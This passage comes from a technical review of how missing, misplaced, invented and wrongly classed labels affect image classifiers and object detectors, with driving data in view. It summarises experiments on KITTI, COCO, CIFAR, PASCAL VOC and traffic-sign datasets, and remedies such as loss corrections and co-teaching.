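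Whether driving labels meet this condition depends on why labellers miss objects. The condition fails whenever two equally recognisable objects have different omission rates. Missing a smudge that might be a pedestrian or a post is consistent with the condition, because the image is ambiguous for both the labeller and the detector. Omissions in crowds violate it, because a labeller may skip a clearly visible person among forty others to save time. The omissions that Penquitt and colleagues found include both hard-to-see and crowded objects, so they probably have both causes.

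Researchers who study incomplete labels in other fields think labels are rarely missing at a constant rate. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, say that most such data have a selection bias, for example because the labelled cases were easier to obtain or more obvious. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, say the assumption of a constant rate is "seldom met in practice".

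### Learning from labelled objects and unlabelled regions

Both papers belong to positive-unlabelled learning, in which some positive examples have labels and everything else might be positive or negative. Medical records have this form, since a missing diagnosis does not prove that a patient is healthy. Yang and colleagues proposed treating object detection the same way, so that a region without a box counts as unknown instead of background.

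Their method estimates the loss that complete labels would have produced. Let π be the share of candidate regions that really hold an object. The detector needs the loss on true background, but it has no reliable examples of background. It does have a pool of all regions, which is a mixture of objects (a share π) and background (a share 1 − π). Rearranging the mixture gives

(1 − π) × loss on background = background loss over all regions − π × background loss over objects

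"Background loss" is the penalty a region would receive if its correct answer were "background". Suppose 10% of regions hold objects, and the average background loss is 0.30 over all regions and 2.30 over labelled objects, which is the value for an object scored at 0.9. The corrected figure is 0.30 − 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.07, so most of the original penalty came from real objects rather than false alarms.

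A flexible network can overfit until the corrected figure becomes negative, so Yang and colleagues set its minimum to zero. The value of π is close to zero when training begins and rises as the detector learns to propose better regions. They estimated it as the share of proposals with a score of at least 0.5, averaged over recent images.

In tests on everyday photographs with randomly deleted boxes, the corrected loss beat the ordinary one over a wide range of deletion rates, but it did not fully make up for the missing labels. For the same number of labelled objects, a small set of completely labelled images trained a better detector than a larger set of partly labelled ones, even with the correction. A company with a fixed labelling budget would therefore do better to label every object in fewer images than to label more images partly.

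The correction works only if the labelled objects are a fair sample of all objects, because it uses them to estimate the loss on the unlabelled ones. Deleting labels at random guarantees this. If labellers miss 60% of distant cyclists but 5% of near cars, the sample is no longer fair and the estimate mostly reflects near cars.

According to Kumagai and colleagues, existing methods for uneven labelling rely on strong assumptions, such as no overlap in appearance between positives and negatives, and perform much worse when those assumptions fail. Their method needs a confidence for each labelled example, which could be the share of annotators who marked it. It weights each example by the probability that it is positive divided by the probability that it has a label. A labelled distant cyclist would count 2.5 times (0.95/0.38), and a labelled near car 1.05 times.

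Kumagai and colleagues tested this on two-class problems, not on object detection. It also requires labellers to mark every kind of object at least some of the time. If a class list leaves out trams, as one of Saeeda's interviewees described, the omission rate for trams is 100%, so their learned score is zero and no weight can raise it.

### How much extra data random errors cost

Random errors average out, but only with more data. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a survey of the theory, explains that random errors preserve the expected ordering of classifiers. Suppose that labellers flip each of two classes at rate ε, and that a classifier has a true error rate R. It disagrees with the noisy label either when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong. Its disagreement rate is therefore

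(1 − ε)R + ε(1 − R) = ε + (1 − 2ε)R

If binary labels are flipped at random with probability ε = 30%, classifiers with true error rates of 2% and 5% disagree with the labels 30.8% and 32% of the time. The better classifier still has the lower measured error, but the gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.2. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap 0.4 times as wide takes 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many labels. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives the same factor, 1/(1 − 2ε)², for the number of labels that a standard method needs.

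The same calculation applies to the experiments in which Rolnick and colleagues added α randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Only a share 1/(1 + α) of the labels is then reliably correct, so the signal falls to 1/(1 + α) of its original size. Matching the original ratio of signal to sampling error takes (1 + α)² times as much data in total, including 1 + α times as many correctly labelled examples. The formula from Zhu and colleagues gives the same growth when κ equals 1/(1 + α).

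| Random labels per correct label (α) | Total data needed | Correct labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.21 times | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 10 | 121 times | 11 times |

The measurements agree fairly well with the rule. On handwritten digits, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy at α = 10, and about 10,000 at α = 50. That is an increase by a factor of 5, and the rule predicts 51/11, or about 4.6.

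They also examined how the errors cancel during training. A network updates its weights using the average gradient over a batch of examples. Random labels pull the prediction towards every class equally, so in a large batch their effects mostly cancel. To imitate an infinitely large batch, the researchers replaced the random labels with a fixed term in the loss that favours equal probabilities for all classes. Accuracy then did not fall as α rose. Missing labels do not cancel in this way, because they all pull an object's score towards background.

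At the error rates that careful labelling produces, a modest amount of extra data makes up for random errors. One random label for every ten correct ones calls for 21% more data, which a company with a large fleet can collect easily. The extra data must contain the affected class, however. More images of ordinary traffic add few school buses, for example.

### Memorising wrong labels

All these results assume that the network pools the labels of similar examples. A large network can instead fit every training label individually, including the wrong ones. Priebe and colleagues acknowledge that a network that memorises noisy labels may generalise poorly.

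Pooling labels can average out random errors. Suppose a classifier gives each new object the label of the most similar training example, and 10% of the training labels are wrong at random. Even if the classes are easy to tell apart, the classifier will be wrong about 10% of the time, however large the dataset is. If it instead takes a vote among the 11 most similar examples, using the same training labels, it fails only when at least six of the 11 are mislabelled, which happens about 0.03% of the time.

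Memorising can do less damage than this. Overfitting is called benign if a model reproduces every wrong training label and still approaches the lowest possible error as the data grow. This can happen if each wrong label distorts predictions only in a tiny region around its own example, where new examples almost never fall. Overfitting is often called tempered if the error settles above the minimum but well below that of guessing, as it does for the classifier that copies one neighbour. It is called catastrophic if the predictions become useless.

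Random label errors do not always average out. When Zhu and colleagues trained a large image network end to end on randomly corrupted labels, its accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased. The noise hardly affected a linear classifier trained on features that another network had already learned, because the classifier was not flexible enough to fit individual errors.

Work cited by Priebe and colleagues found that gradients from correct labels dominate early in training and those from wrong labels dominate later. Correctly labelled examples of a class share a pattern, so their gradients add up, while the network has to learn each random error separately. Stopping training early can therefore preserve the shared pattern. A proof Priebe and colleagues cite for networks with one hidden layer guarantees this only up to an error rate of 1/(4(K − 1)), or about 3% for ten classes. Their own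 limit is much higher, but it applies to a narrower kind of noise and requires unlimited data.

Yang and colleagues saw a similar conflict in an object detector. They deleted 10% of the boxes in a set of photographs and checked, before and after each training step, whether the detector found the objects that had lost their boxes. Over the first five passes through the data, it found a growing share of them because it had learned their appearance from labelled objects of the same class. But each time it trained on an image with a deleted box, it became less likely to find the unlabelled object. In one photograph where only a sofa had a label, the detector repeatedly found two monitors and a chair and then lost them again.

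Zhang and colleagues based a remedy on this behaviour. Their loss reverses the correction for any doubtful region that the detector scores as more likely to be an object than background. Training failed to converge when they extended the reversal to weaker detections, because an untrained network's predictions are still unreliable.

These remedies depend on the detector having learned the class properly from other examples. If 30% of labels are missing, spread evenly, an unmistakable object still scores about 0.67, and the loss of Zhang and colleagues would keep it from being trained as background. If labellers skip 60% of distant cyclists, the missing labels form a consistent pattern, which a network can learn as early and as easily as a correct one. The cyclist's score settles near 0.38, below the point at which the reversal starts, so training continues to treat the cyclist as background.

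## Experiments with corrupted labels in image classification

The best experimental evidence that label errors average out is still a 2017 study by Rolnick and colleagues, who added α randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. Because some random labels are correct by chance, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct with ten classes and α = 100, compared with 10.1 for pure guessing. The researchers then tested the networks on images without added noise.

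| Dataset | Classes | Random labels per correct label (α) | Share of labels that were wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 100 | 89% | over 90% accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs of animals and vehicles) | 10 | 10 | 82% | over 85% accuracy |
| ImageNet (web photographs) | 1,000 | 5 | 83% | over 70% top-5 accuracy |

Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five best predictions. These results came from the strongest networks. On MNIST at α = 100, a convolutional network reached 91%, while a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only 40%.

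The added examples were mostly the same images again, with new random labels. To check that this repetition did not help, the researchers trained one network on 2,500 correctly labelled digits plus randomly labelled copies of them, and another on the same 2,500 plus randomly labelled images it had not otherwise seen. The results were essentially identical. They also tried several learning rates (the size of each training step) at every noise level and kept the best. Smaller steps worked better on noisier data, so a company that kept the settings it had tuned on clean data might get worse results.

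### Biased labels, critical amounts and batches

Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors biased towards particular classes. They fixed α at 20 on MNIST, where uniform noise gives the correct label a share of about 14% and each wrong label about 9.5%. They then raised the share of one wrong label in steps until it equalled that of the correct one. Across runs, the favoured label was the digit most easily confused with the true one, the least easily confused digit, or a random one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two shares were almost equal, consistent with the tipping points that the theory predicts, and the choice of favoured digit made little difference.

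Mislabelled training images did less harm when they were unrelated to the test images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only about half as much when the added examples came from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, as when they came from CIFAR-10 itself. Adding randomly labelled white noise did not appreciably reduce accuracy, probably because it looks nothing like the test images.

Noisier training sets also have to be larger. Reaching 90% accuracy on MNIST took about 22,000 examples at α = 10 and about 510,000 at α = 50, including both correctly and randomly labelled ones. Accuracy soon levelled off above this size, and an 18-layer network on ImageNet behaved similarly.

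Random labels also shrink the effective batch, the number of examples in a training step that contribute a useful signal. Rolnick and colleagues varied the batch from 32 to 256 images and found that larger batches tolerated more noise. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, measured the mechanism in a small language model before training. When they doubled the batch from four to eight text samples with half the words corrupted, the combined gradient from correct words grew by a factor of 1.9 and the one from corrupted words by 1.45. These factors are close to the 2 expected for gradients that all point the same way and the √2 (1.41) expected for independent random ones.

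### Keeping the correct labels

All these experiments kept the number of correct labels the same while adding wrong ones. When labellers work on a fixed set of recordings, each mistake also leaves one fewer correct label. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples hurt a network's performance more than gaining wrong ones, and that clean labels always gave better results than noisy labels when the amount of data was equal.

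Peng and Jin repeated the test on a larger scale with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, of 86 million parameters. Trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images with correct labels, it scored 73.8%. When half the labels were wrong at random, it scored 74.8% after training for twice as long, which kept the number of correct labels it trained on the same. When the training time was not increased, so that wrong labels replaced correct ones, it scored 71.1%.

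Label errors did more harm on smaller datasets. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 45.9%, even with the extra training. Peng and Jin attribute the full dataset's better result to the amount of correct information it contains. But it also has ten times as many classes, which in theory raises the tolerance for random errors, and they acknowledge that they did not separate the two effects. They also introduced the errors during training rather than once beforehand, so an image could have a wrong label in one pass and the correct one in the next. This is a milder problem than a labeller's permanent mistake.

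Their most useful comparison for driving data replaced random errors with consistent ones. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they changed each corrupted label to the next class in the list, so all the mislabelled images from a given class got the same wrong label. The table gives test accuracy.

| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, consistent | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
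| 0% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 79.0% | 75.5% |
| 9% | 95.1% | 94.2% | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| 23% | 90.2% | 91.3% | 67.7% | 74.1% |
| 33% | 89.2% | 88.0% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 40.7% | 61.7% | 33.4% |

The two runs without errors used the same settings but still differ by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on CIFAR-100, so gaps of that size are weak evidence of a real effect. Consistent errors did no clear extra damage when up to a third of the labels were wrong. Accuracy collapsed at 50%, where errors that all go to one class make the wrong label as common as the right one. A network that cannot tell which of the two is right should lose about half its accuracy, and these networks lost slightly more than half.

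### Mistakes that people make

None of these errors depended on the image. To study errors that do, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Three workers labelled each image, and about 18% of their labels were wrong. Taking the majority vote cut the error rate to 9%. The researchers also built a set called "worst" by choosing a wrong label wherever any worker had given one, which made 40% of the labels wrong. The figure would have been 44% if the workers had erred independently. Their mistakes therefore tended to fall on the same images, which makes majority voting less effective.

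Workers' mistakes depended partly on how the images looked. Workers confused trucks and cars far more often than other pairs, and tended to choose "automobile". The researchers sorted the images of each class into five groups by appearance and compared the error rates across groups. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the errors depended only on the class (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶).

To find out whether this matters for training, they simulated errors at the same rate and with the same confusions between classes, but spread them at random within each class. They then trained the same 34-layer network on both versions.

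| Label set | Wrong labels | Accuracy, human errors | Accuracy, simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Majority vote | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| First worker's label | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| Worst | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

When 9% of labels were wrong, human errors lowered accuracy by 5.2 points and simulated errors by 0.8. The human errors did almost as much harm as simulated errors in 40% of labels. The network also memorised the human errors more easily, which Wei and colleagues attribute to people mislabelling the more misleading images. If a truck that looks like a car is labelled "car", the label fits what the network has learned about cars, so little in the data contradicts it.

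On CIFAR-100, where one worker labelled each image and 40% of the labels were wrong, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 55.5% with human errors and to 56.7% with simulated ones. The small gap may mean that confusion between classes accounts for most of the harm. Most classes were mislabelled mainly as two or three similar-looking ones, and for a few, including streetcars, a wrong label was more common than the correct one.

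Better training can recover much of the lost accuracy. DivideMix, a method that trains two networks and treats doubtful labels separately, reached 92.6% accuracy on the worst label set, and its accuracy differed by only 0.3 points between human and simulated errors. Such extreme error rates are unusual. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten popular test sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation images. CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, which makes them hard to label, although a distant cyclist may cover even fewer pixels in a camera image.

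Many researchers still simulate errors by class alone. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) uses uniform errors and errors modelled on a trained network's confusions, at rates from 10% to 50%. *Step-E* (2025), a method for cleaning data during training, uses the human labels instead because simple flips only roughly resemble real mistakes. In *LARP* (2025), however, replacing uniform noise with the first workers' labels gave similar results. But it measures the loss from filtering a dataset once for several different models, so it doesn't show that the two kinds of error harm a given model equally.

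The argument that label errors cancel out is also still in use. *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025) cites Rolnick's experiments to support training on labels from another model, but notes that how readily a network learns wrong labels depends on whether they are consistently related to the input.

### Traffic signs

Chan, Narayanan and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, ran similar tests on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 39,209 training images of signs in 43 classes. They replaced between 10% and 80% of the labels with random wrong ones and trained seven types of network, with 20 runs for each configuration. The best accuracy on the test signs was 94.7% with the original labels and 89.0% with 30% wrong labels, so the error rate roughly doubled.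 One network trained on the corrupted labels misclassified a 70 km/h speed limit sign as a warning of a right-hand curve.

A majority vote among the seven networks was much steadier, falling only from 92.4% to 91.6%. Even when half the labels were wrong and four of the seven networks misread the speed limit sign, each gave a different wrong answer, so a car could at least detect the disagreement. This protection relies on the errors being random. If labellers had consistently marked 70 km/h signs as 80, the networks would probably have agreed on the wrong answer.

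The team also found that more accurate networks were not always more robust, and that shallow networks often lost less accuracy than deep ones. Rolnick and colleagues, however, had found larger networks more robust. One possible reason for the difference is that their training data kept all the correct labels, while each wrong label in the sign data replaced a correct one, and the limited number of images made these errors harder to offset.

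*The Fault in Our Data Stars*, a follow-up by Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, compared wrong labels with missing images. The team mislabelled or deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the sign data, then counted the signs that a network had read correctly after clean training but now got wrong. Deletion harmed every network less than wrong labels did, and most could still learn well from half the images. The accuracy figures in the 2021 paper are less clear. The best single network scored 86.4% after losing 30% of its images, compared with 89.0% when 30% of the labels were wrong.

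The same follow-up tested five remedies. Voting among five networks worked best but took five times as much computing at inference, which is a real drawback in a car. Label smoothing came second and added little computing. It softens the training target, for example from 0, 1, 0 to 0.03, 0.93, 0.03, so the network is pushed less strongly towards any one label, including a wrong one.

Real errors in sign labels can matter even when they are few. *Labeling tools are great, but what about quality checks?* (Cłapa, 2023) describes a test on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, which has 206,000 signs in 401 classes. In about 30 minutes, a reviewer removed the 3% of speed-limit labels that were wrong, roughly 190 labels or 0.1% of the dataset. Averaged over 20 training runs, the error rate fell from 10.42% to 8.49% on speed signs, but only from 7.28% to 7.05% on all signs. The figures come from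 the developers of the review tool, and if the clean-up also covered test signs, part of the gain would come from more accurate scoring.

### From a single sign to a road scene

These findings apply most directly to a network that reads cropped signs, and to the part of a detector that decides whether a box holds a car, a van or a truck. Both assign one class to one object, so labelling mistakes can take the same forms. A software fault that swaps classes at random should reduce performance only slightly. Vans labelled as cars because they look similar are more worrying, because these mistakes resemble the human errors that reduced performance six times as much as simulated ones at a 9% error rate.

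Missing labels in detection have no equivalent in image classification, because a classifier has no background class. An unlabelled sign image drops out of training instead of counting as background, and the sign experiments suggest that a network can do without many such images. Spurious labels also differ between the two tasks. Rolnick's pictures from CIFAR-100 had no correct answer among the ten classes, so a random label on them contradicted little. In a detector, the correct answer for a patch of empty road is "background", and a spurious box directly contradicts it.

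Telling objects from background is also a two-class problem, and such problems can be fragile. In the follow-up study, Chan and colleagues swapped 10% of the labels on 5,239 chest X-rays, each showing either pneumonia or a normal lung. A 50-layer network's accuracy fell from 90% to 55%, although 10% is far below the tipping point. The small dataset may explain this. With label smoothing, the network misread only 5% of the images that it had classified correctly when trained on clean labels.

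A road image also holds many objects, and a detector's labels can include all of them. This avoids the kind of error Wei and colleagues found in pictures of a man holding a flatfish, which workers had labelled "man" and the original dataset "flatfish". But a detector's labelling errors may be less independent. A classifier's batch of 128 images contains 128 labelling decisions, which were independent in Rolnick's experiments. A detector's batch usually holds far fewer images, and one person may have labelled everything in each of them. If that person skipped a whole row of parked cars, the rest of the batch does little to offset the errors.

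## Experiments with corrupted labels in object detection

To measure how much label errors harm a detector, researchers deliberately add errors to a training set, retrain the detector and score it on unaltered test labels. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2024, and newer ones mainly test ways to limit the harm.

### Five kinds of error on KITTI

In 2019, Chadwick and Newman trained a small single-stage detector from scratch on 5,985 KITTI images. With the original labels, its AP for cars was 0.629. They then corrupted the training labels in five ways, each at two rates.

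| Injected error | AP at 25% | AP at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Missing boxes | 0.593 | 0.518 |
| Shifted and resized boxes | 0.577 | 0.502 |
| Extra boxes | 0.560 | 0.587 |
| Wrong classes | 0.506 | 0.385 |
| Missing, shifted and extra boxes together | 0.457 | 0.317 |

The rates for missing and shifted boxes are shares of all boxes, while those for extra boxes and wrong classes are shares of images. KITTI has about five labelled objects per image, so one extra box in a quarter of the images adds only about 5% to the total number of boxes. Chadwick and Newman reported a single score for each setting, and the results for extra boxes are uneven, so differences of about 0.03 may be due to chance.

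The larger losses are more reliable. Deleting half of the boxes lowered AP by only 18%. Wrong classes did more harm, partly because the errors were consistent. In each affected image, every object was labelled with the next class in the list, so all the mislabelled cars received the same wrong class. At 50% corruption, cars had that label as often as "car", and AP fell by 39%.

At 25% corruption, the separate losses from missing, shifted and extra boxes add up to 0.157, compared with a loss of 0.172 when all three errors occurred together. At 50%, the figures are 0.280 and 0.312. The losses in this experiment were therefore roughly additive.

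### Missing boxes

In the 2018 test by Wu and colleagues, deleting 30% of the training boxes lowered a two-stage detector's mAP by only about 5 points, because its scores fell but mostly kept their order. To check whether the detector had memorised the missing labels, the researchers also scored it on its own training images, with the deleted boxes restored to the ground truth. If it had memorised them, it would have treated 30% of the objects as background, and its mAP would have been no higher than about 70. The measured mAP was 84, so the detector had learned what the objects looked like from the remaining labels and still recognised many that had been marked as background in training.

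The tolerance has limits, since removing half of the boxes led to a loss of 12 points. Wu and colleagues also kept at least one box in every image and deleted the same share from each class, so no class came close to disappearing.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on RetinaNet, a single-stage detector. They expected corrupted labels to harm it more because it trains on every anchor in the image rather than a small sample. The table compares it with a version of Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. The scores are mAP on PASCAL VOC, which Wu and colleagues also used.

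| Boxes deleted | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.768 | 0.778 |
| 21% | 0.716 | 0.751 |
| 39% | 0.674 | 0.717 |
| 65% | 0.598 | 0.597 |

RetinaNet lost about twice as much performance as Faster R-CNN when 21% of the boxes were missing. When 65% were missing, leaving only one box per image, Faster R-CNN's two-stage design no longer gave it an advantage.

RetinaNet's loss function adds to the problem. Anchors on empty background vastly outnumber those on objects, so RetinaNet uses focal loss, which shrinks the contribution of easy examples:

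L = −(1 − p)^γ ln p

Here p is the probability that the detector gives to the labelled answer, and γ is usually 2. The full version also has a constant that balances the classes. If a patch of road gets an object score of 0.1, p is 0.9 and the weight (1 − p)² is 0.01. If an unlabelled car gets a score of 0.9, the labelled answer is "background", so p is 0.1 and the weight is 0.81. The unlabelled car therefore gets 81 times the weight of the road, and its log loss is also larger.

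*Every human makes mistakes* (Michielsen, 2024), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes earlier tests that compared focal loss with ordinary log loss in single-stage detectors. When the labels contained many errors, performance fell more with focal loss. Raising γ made focal loss more robust, and at extreme values of γ the noise level hardly mattered.

A calculation suggests why. If labellers miss 30% of objects that are easy to recognise, the object score that minimises log loss is 0.70. For focal loss with γ = 2 and no balancing constant, it is about 0.58, and as γ rises it moves towards 0.5 for almost any omission rate. A large γ therefore makes scores depend less on how often labels are missing, but it also brings them closer together, which makes a good operating threshold harder to set.

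Other experiments contradict the view that two-stage detectors are more robust. In Michielsen's tests on PASCAL VOC, YOLOv8, a more recent single-stage detector, lost about 4% of its score with 30% of the boxes missing, while the two-stage Faster R-CNN lost 12% with 10% missing. The comparison is weak because Michielsen trained Faster R-CNN once for up to 10 passes through the data and YOLOv8 three times for 100 passes.

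Ryoo, Jo and colleagues (2023) provide stronger evidence in *Universal Noise Annotation*, where they mixed four kinds of label error in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. With each kind at a rate of 20%, Faster R-CNN's average precision (AP) fell from 37.4 to 26.6, and RetinaNet's from 36.5 to 27.6. They suggest that Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, is more sensitive because its first stage also learns from the labels.

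The kind of error may explain the disagreement. Wu and colleagues found that missing boxes in the first stage's labels made no difference. Invented boxes could do more harm there, since the first stage has few positive examples and each false one has more effect. Michielsen's results fit this explanation. Adding small extra boxes, equal in number to 10% of the real ones, lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 18% and barely changed YOLOv8's, though the 18% figure again comes from a single run.

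### Wrong classes and a safety-weighted score

In 2023, Chan and colleagues tested five kinds of label error. Two changed a label's class, either to any other class or to one from a different broad category, such as from traffic light to person. The other three moved and shrank a box, deleted it, or added a copy of it at a random place. The team used traffic photographs from COCO, scenes from the CARLA driving simulator and a set of chest X-rays, and trained each of three detectors 20 times per setting.

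Their first attempt, which put one error into each of 10% or 30% of the training images, had no measurable effect. The traffic photographs had about seven labelled objects each, so errors in 10% of the images affected only 1.4% of the labels. When they raised the rates to 10% and 30% of all labels, the effects became clear.

Chan and colleagues argue that mAP hides some of the damage, because it treats every false detection alike. As described earlier, their safety-weighted score, called object precision delta, leaves out objects that the detector got wrong even after clean training and penalises confusion between broad categories more heavily. It does the second by weighting each false detection when calculating precision:

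precision = correct / (correct + w × false)

The weight w is 0.5 if the detector confused two classes in the same broad category, 2 if it confused classes from different broad categories, and 1 for a class that has no broad category.

For example, suppose an image contains two cars and the detector reports three, of which the second most confident is false. Ordinary AP is 0.83. If the false car is really a truck, the weighted score is 0.90, because the mistake counts for half. If it is really a person, the score is 0.75.

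When 10% of the class labels were wrong, YOLOv3, a single-stage detector, lost 9% of its mAP on the traffic photographs but 31% of its weighted score. Many of the new mistakes must therefore have been confusions between categories.

Part of this gap comes from the way the team injected the errors. A class chosen at random from 15 will often belong to another category, whereas labellers mostly confuse similar things, such as vans and cars. Those confusions would probably affect the weighted score less. The weights are also a matter of judgement, and the team tried several combinations before settling on 0.5 and 2. The score also ignores distance, so a mistake 100 metres away counts as much as one directly in front of the car.

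The weighted score also showed harm from misplaced boxes. With 10% of the boxes moved and shrunk, a smaller version of YOLOv3 kept nearly the same mAP (0.43 instead of 0.44), but its weighted score dropped from 0.59 to 0.51. Performance fell most on small objects such as people and stop signs, although Chan and colleagues had expected all classes to be affected equally. They suggest that objects in the same category tend to have boxes of similar size, so boxes of the wrong size can lead the detector to confuse categories.

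### Misplaced and invented boxes

The effect of a misplaced box depends on how far it has moved. *Towards Noise-resistant Object Detection with Noisy Annotations* (2020) describes tests that randomly shifted box edges by up to 40% of the box's width or height. At that level, the average IoU between the shifted and original boxes was 0.45, below the usual matching threshold of 0.5, so severe position errors act partly like missing labels.

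Smaller shifts mainly make the detector's boxes less precise. Michielsen moved box centres and changed box sizes by about 10%. With 40% of the boxes altered, YOLOv8 lost 10% of its mAP (averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95) on PASCAL VOC. At the strictest threshold, 0.95, its score fell from 0.14 to 0.025 when half of the boxes were altered. The detector still found most objects but seldom placed a box almost exactly. *Narrowing the Gap* (2022) also reports a noticeable drop in performance on COCO after adding random shifts to the boxes.

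Invented boxes did the least harm in most tests. Chan and colleagues found little effect on either mAP or the weighted score. In Michielsen's tests on PASCAL VOC, the mAP of YOLOv8 stayed between 0.53 and 0.56 even with half as many invented boxes as real ones. This is probably because each random box lands on a different piece of scenery. If a patch of sky is labelled as a bus in one image, the detector still learns from thousands of other patches that sky is background.

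Invented boxes in real datasets can be more consistent than those added in experiments. Ryoo and colleagues give the example of labellers marking the picture of a truck on a traffic sign as a truck. If labellers did this for every such sign, the detector would be trained on the same error each time, with no correct examples to counter it.

### How the errors compare

Ryoo and colleagues give the cleanest comparison between kinds of error, because they injected each kind into the same dataset at the same rates and trained the same version of Faster R-CNN. The detector's AP with the original labels was 37.4.

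| Injected error | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 36.5 | 36.0 | 35.0 |
| Misplaced box | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.4 |
| Missing box | 37.1 | 36.8 | 36.1 |
| Invented box | 37.1 | 36.9 | 36.5 |
| All four, each at this rate | 35.7 | 33.1 | 26.6 |

Wrong classes did the most harm per error, as in Chadwick and Newman's test. The class errors were consistent in that test and random here, but they still did almost twice as much harm as missing boxes. However, no single kind of error lowered AP by more than 2.4 points at a 20% rate.

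At high rates, the four kinds of error did more harm together than their separate losses add up to. At 5%, the combined loss was 1.7 points, close to the 1.9-point sum of the separate losses. At 20%, it was 10.8 points, compared with a sum of 6.6. The mixture contains far more errors in total than any single test, so some of the extra harm may come from exceeding what training can absorb. The detector trained on the mixture also confused background with objects much more often, which none of the four kinds of error caused alone. An audit that measures each kind separately could therefore underestimate the harm if several are common in the same dataset.

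The damage also depends on how often labellers make each mistake. When Penquitt and colleagues relabelled Cityscapes, missing boxes amounted to 8.4% of the original total, badly fitting boxes to 3.8% and wrong classes to only 0.1%. By interpolation from the table above, missing boxes at this rate would lower AP by about 0.5 points, misplaced boxes by 0.3 and wrong classes by 0.02. The estimate is rough, because COCO is not a driving dataset and real errors are not random. But it suggests that wrong classes, the most harmful error in these experiments, could matter least in a street dataset. They were more common in KITTI, at 2.6%.

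More recent detectors scored higher than older ones at every noise level, but they did not always lose a smaller share of their AP. With all four errors at 20%, the AP of DINO, a transformer-based detector, fell from 49.0 to 36.5, a loss of 26%. Faster R-CNN lost 29%, but two single-stage detectors, FCOS (2019) and ATSS (2020), lost only 19% and 18%. At 40%, Faster R-CNN fell to an AP of 1.0, while DINO still reached 15.5. A better detector therefore gives some protection, but a company using one should not assume that it tolerates errors better than its predecessor.

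The network that extracts image features also mattered. In Ryoo and colleagues' experiments, Faster R-CNN's AP fell by 29% with an older network but by 19% with the newer ConvNeXt.

### Small objects and small datasets

Michielsen's thesis also compares PASCAL VOC with VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs with many small vehicles and pedestrians, and with a set of 1,116 brain scans, most with one tumour. The table shows how much of its mAP YOLOv8 lost on each dataset. The thesis gives results at different rates for different types of error, so the values are comparable only within a row.

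| Injected error | PASCAL VOC | VisDrone | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the boxes missing | 15% | 30% | about 20% |
| 40% of the boxes misplaced | 10% | below 35% | 35% |
| Half of the classes wrong | 12% | about 12% | 38% |

With half of its boxes misplaced, VisDrone's loss reached 35%. Missing and misplaced boxes did two to three times as much harm on its drone photographs as on PASCAL VOC. A shortage of examples cannot be the reason, because VisDrone has almost ten times as many labelled objects (381,964 against 40,138). Its objects are small, however, and small objects are harder to learn even with correct labels. A shift of a few pixels also moves a small box by a larger share of its width. VisDrone is much more crowded as well, with about 54 objects per image, and the thesis does not separate the effects of object size and crowding.

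mAP generally fell more on the brain scans, the smallest dataset, than on PASCAL VOC. Deleting 10% of the scans' boxes lowered mAP by 10%, but mAP then rose slightly as more boxes were deleted, which suggests large variation between runs. Michielsen trained only once per setting on VisDrone and on the scans, and advises treating these comparisons with caution.

The same pattern appeared within PASCAL VOC. The person class lost the most boxes because it was the most common, yet the detector's results for it were among the most stable. This agrees with the theory that random errors average out when a class has many examples.

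### Training methods that resist errors

Chadwick and Newman adapted co-teaching, a method from image classification, to detectors. Two networks with the same design but different starting weights train side by side. In each batch, each network selects the examples on which its loss is lowest, and the other network learns only from those. The share of examples they discard rises from zero to the estimated share of wrong labels. The method relies on networks learning common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so that a wrong label tends to have a high loss after the first stage of training. It fails if the errors are consistent enough to form a pattern.

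The original method discards whole images, which loses the correct labels in any image that also contains a wrong one. Chadwick and Newman discarded individual objects instead. Ranking all the losses together made training unstable, because the networks could classify everything as background and then discard every labelled object as a supposed error. They therefore ranked the class loss on labelled objects, the class loss on background and the box loss separately. This table shows the AP for cars on KITTI.

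| Errors in the training labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching by image | Co-teaching by object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong classes, 25% of images | 0.506 | 0.617 | 0.613 |
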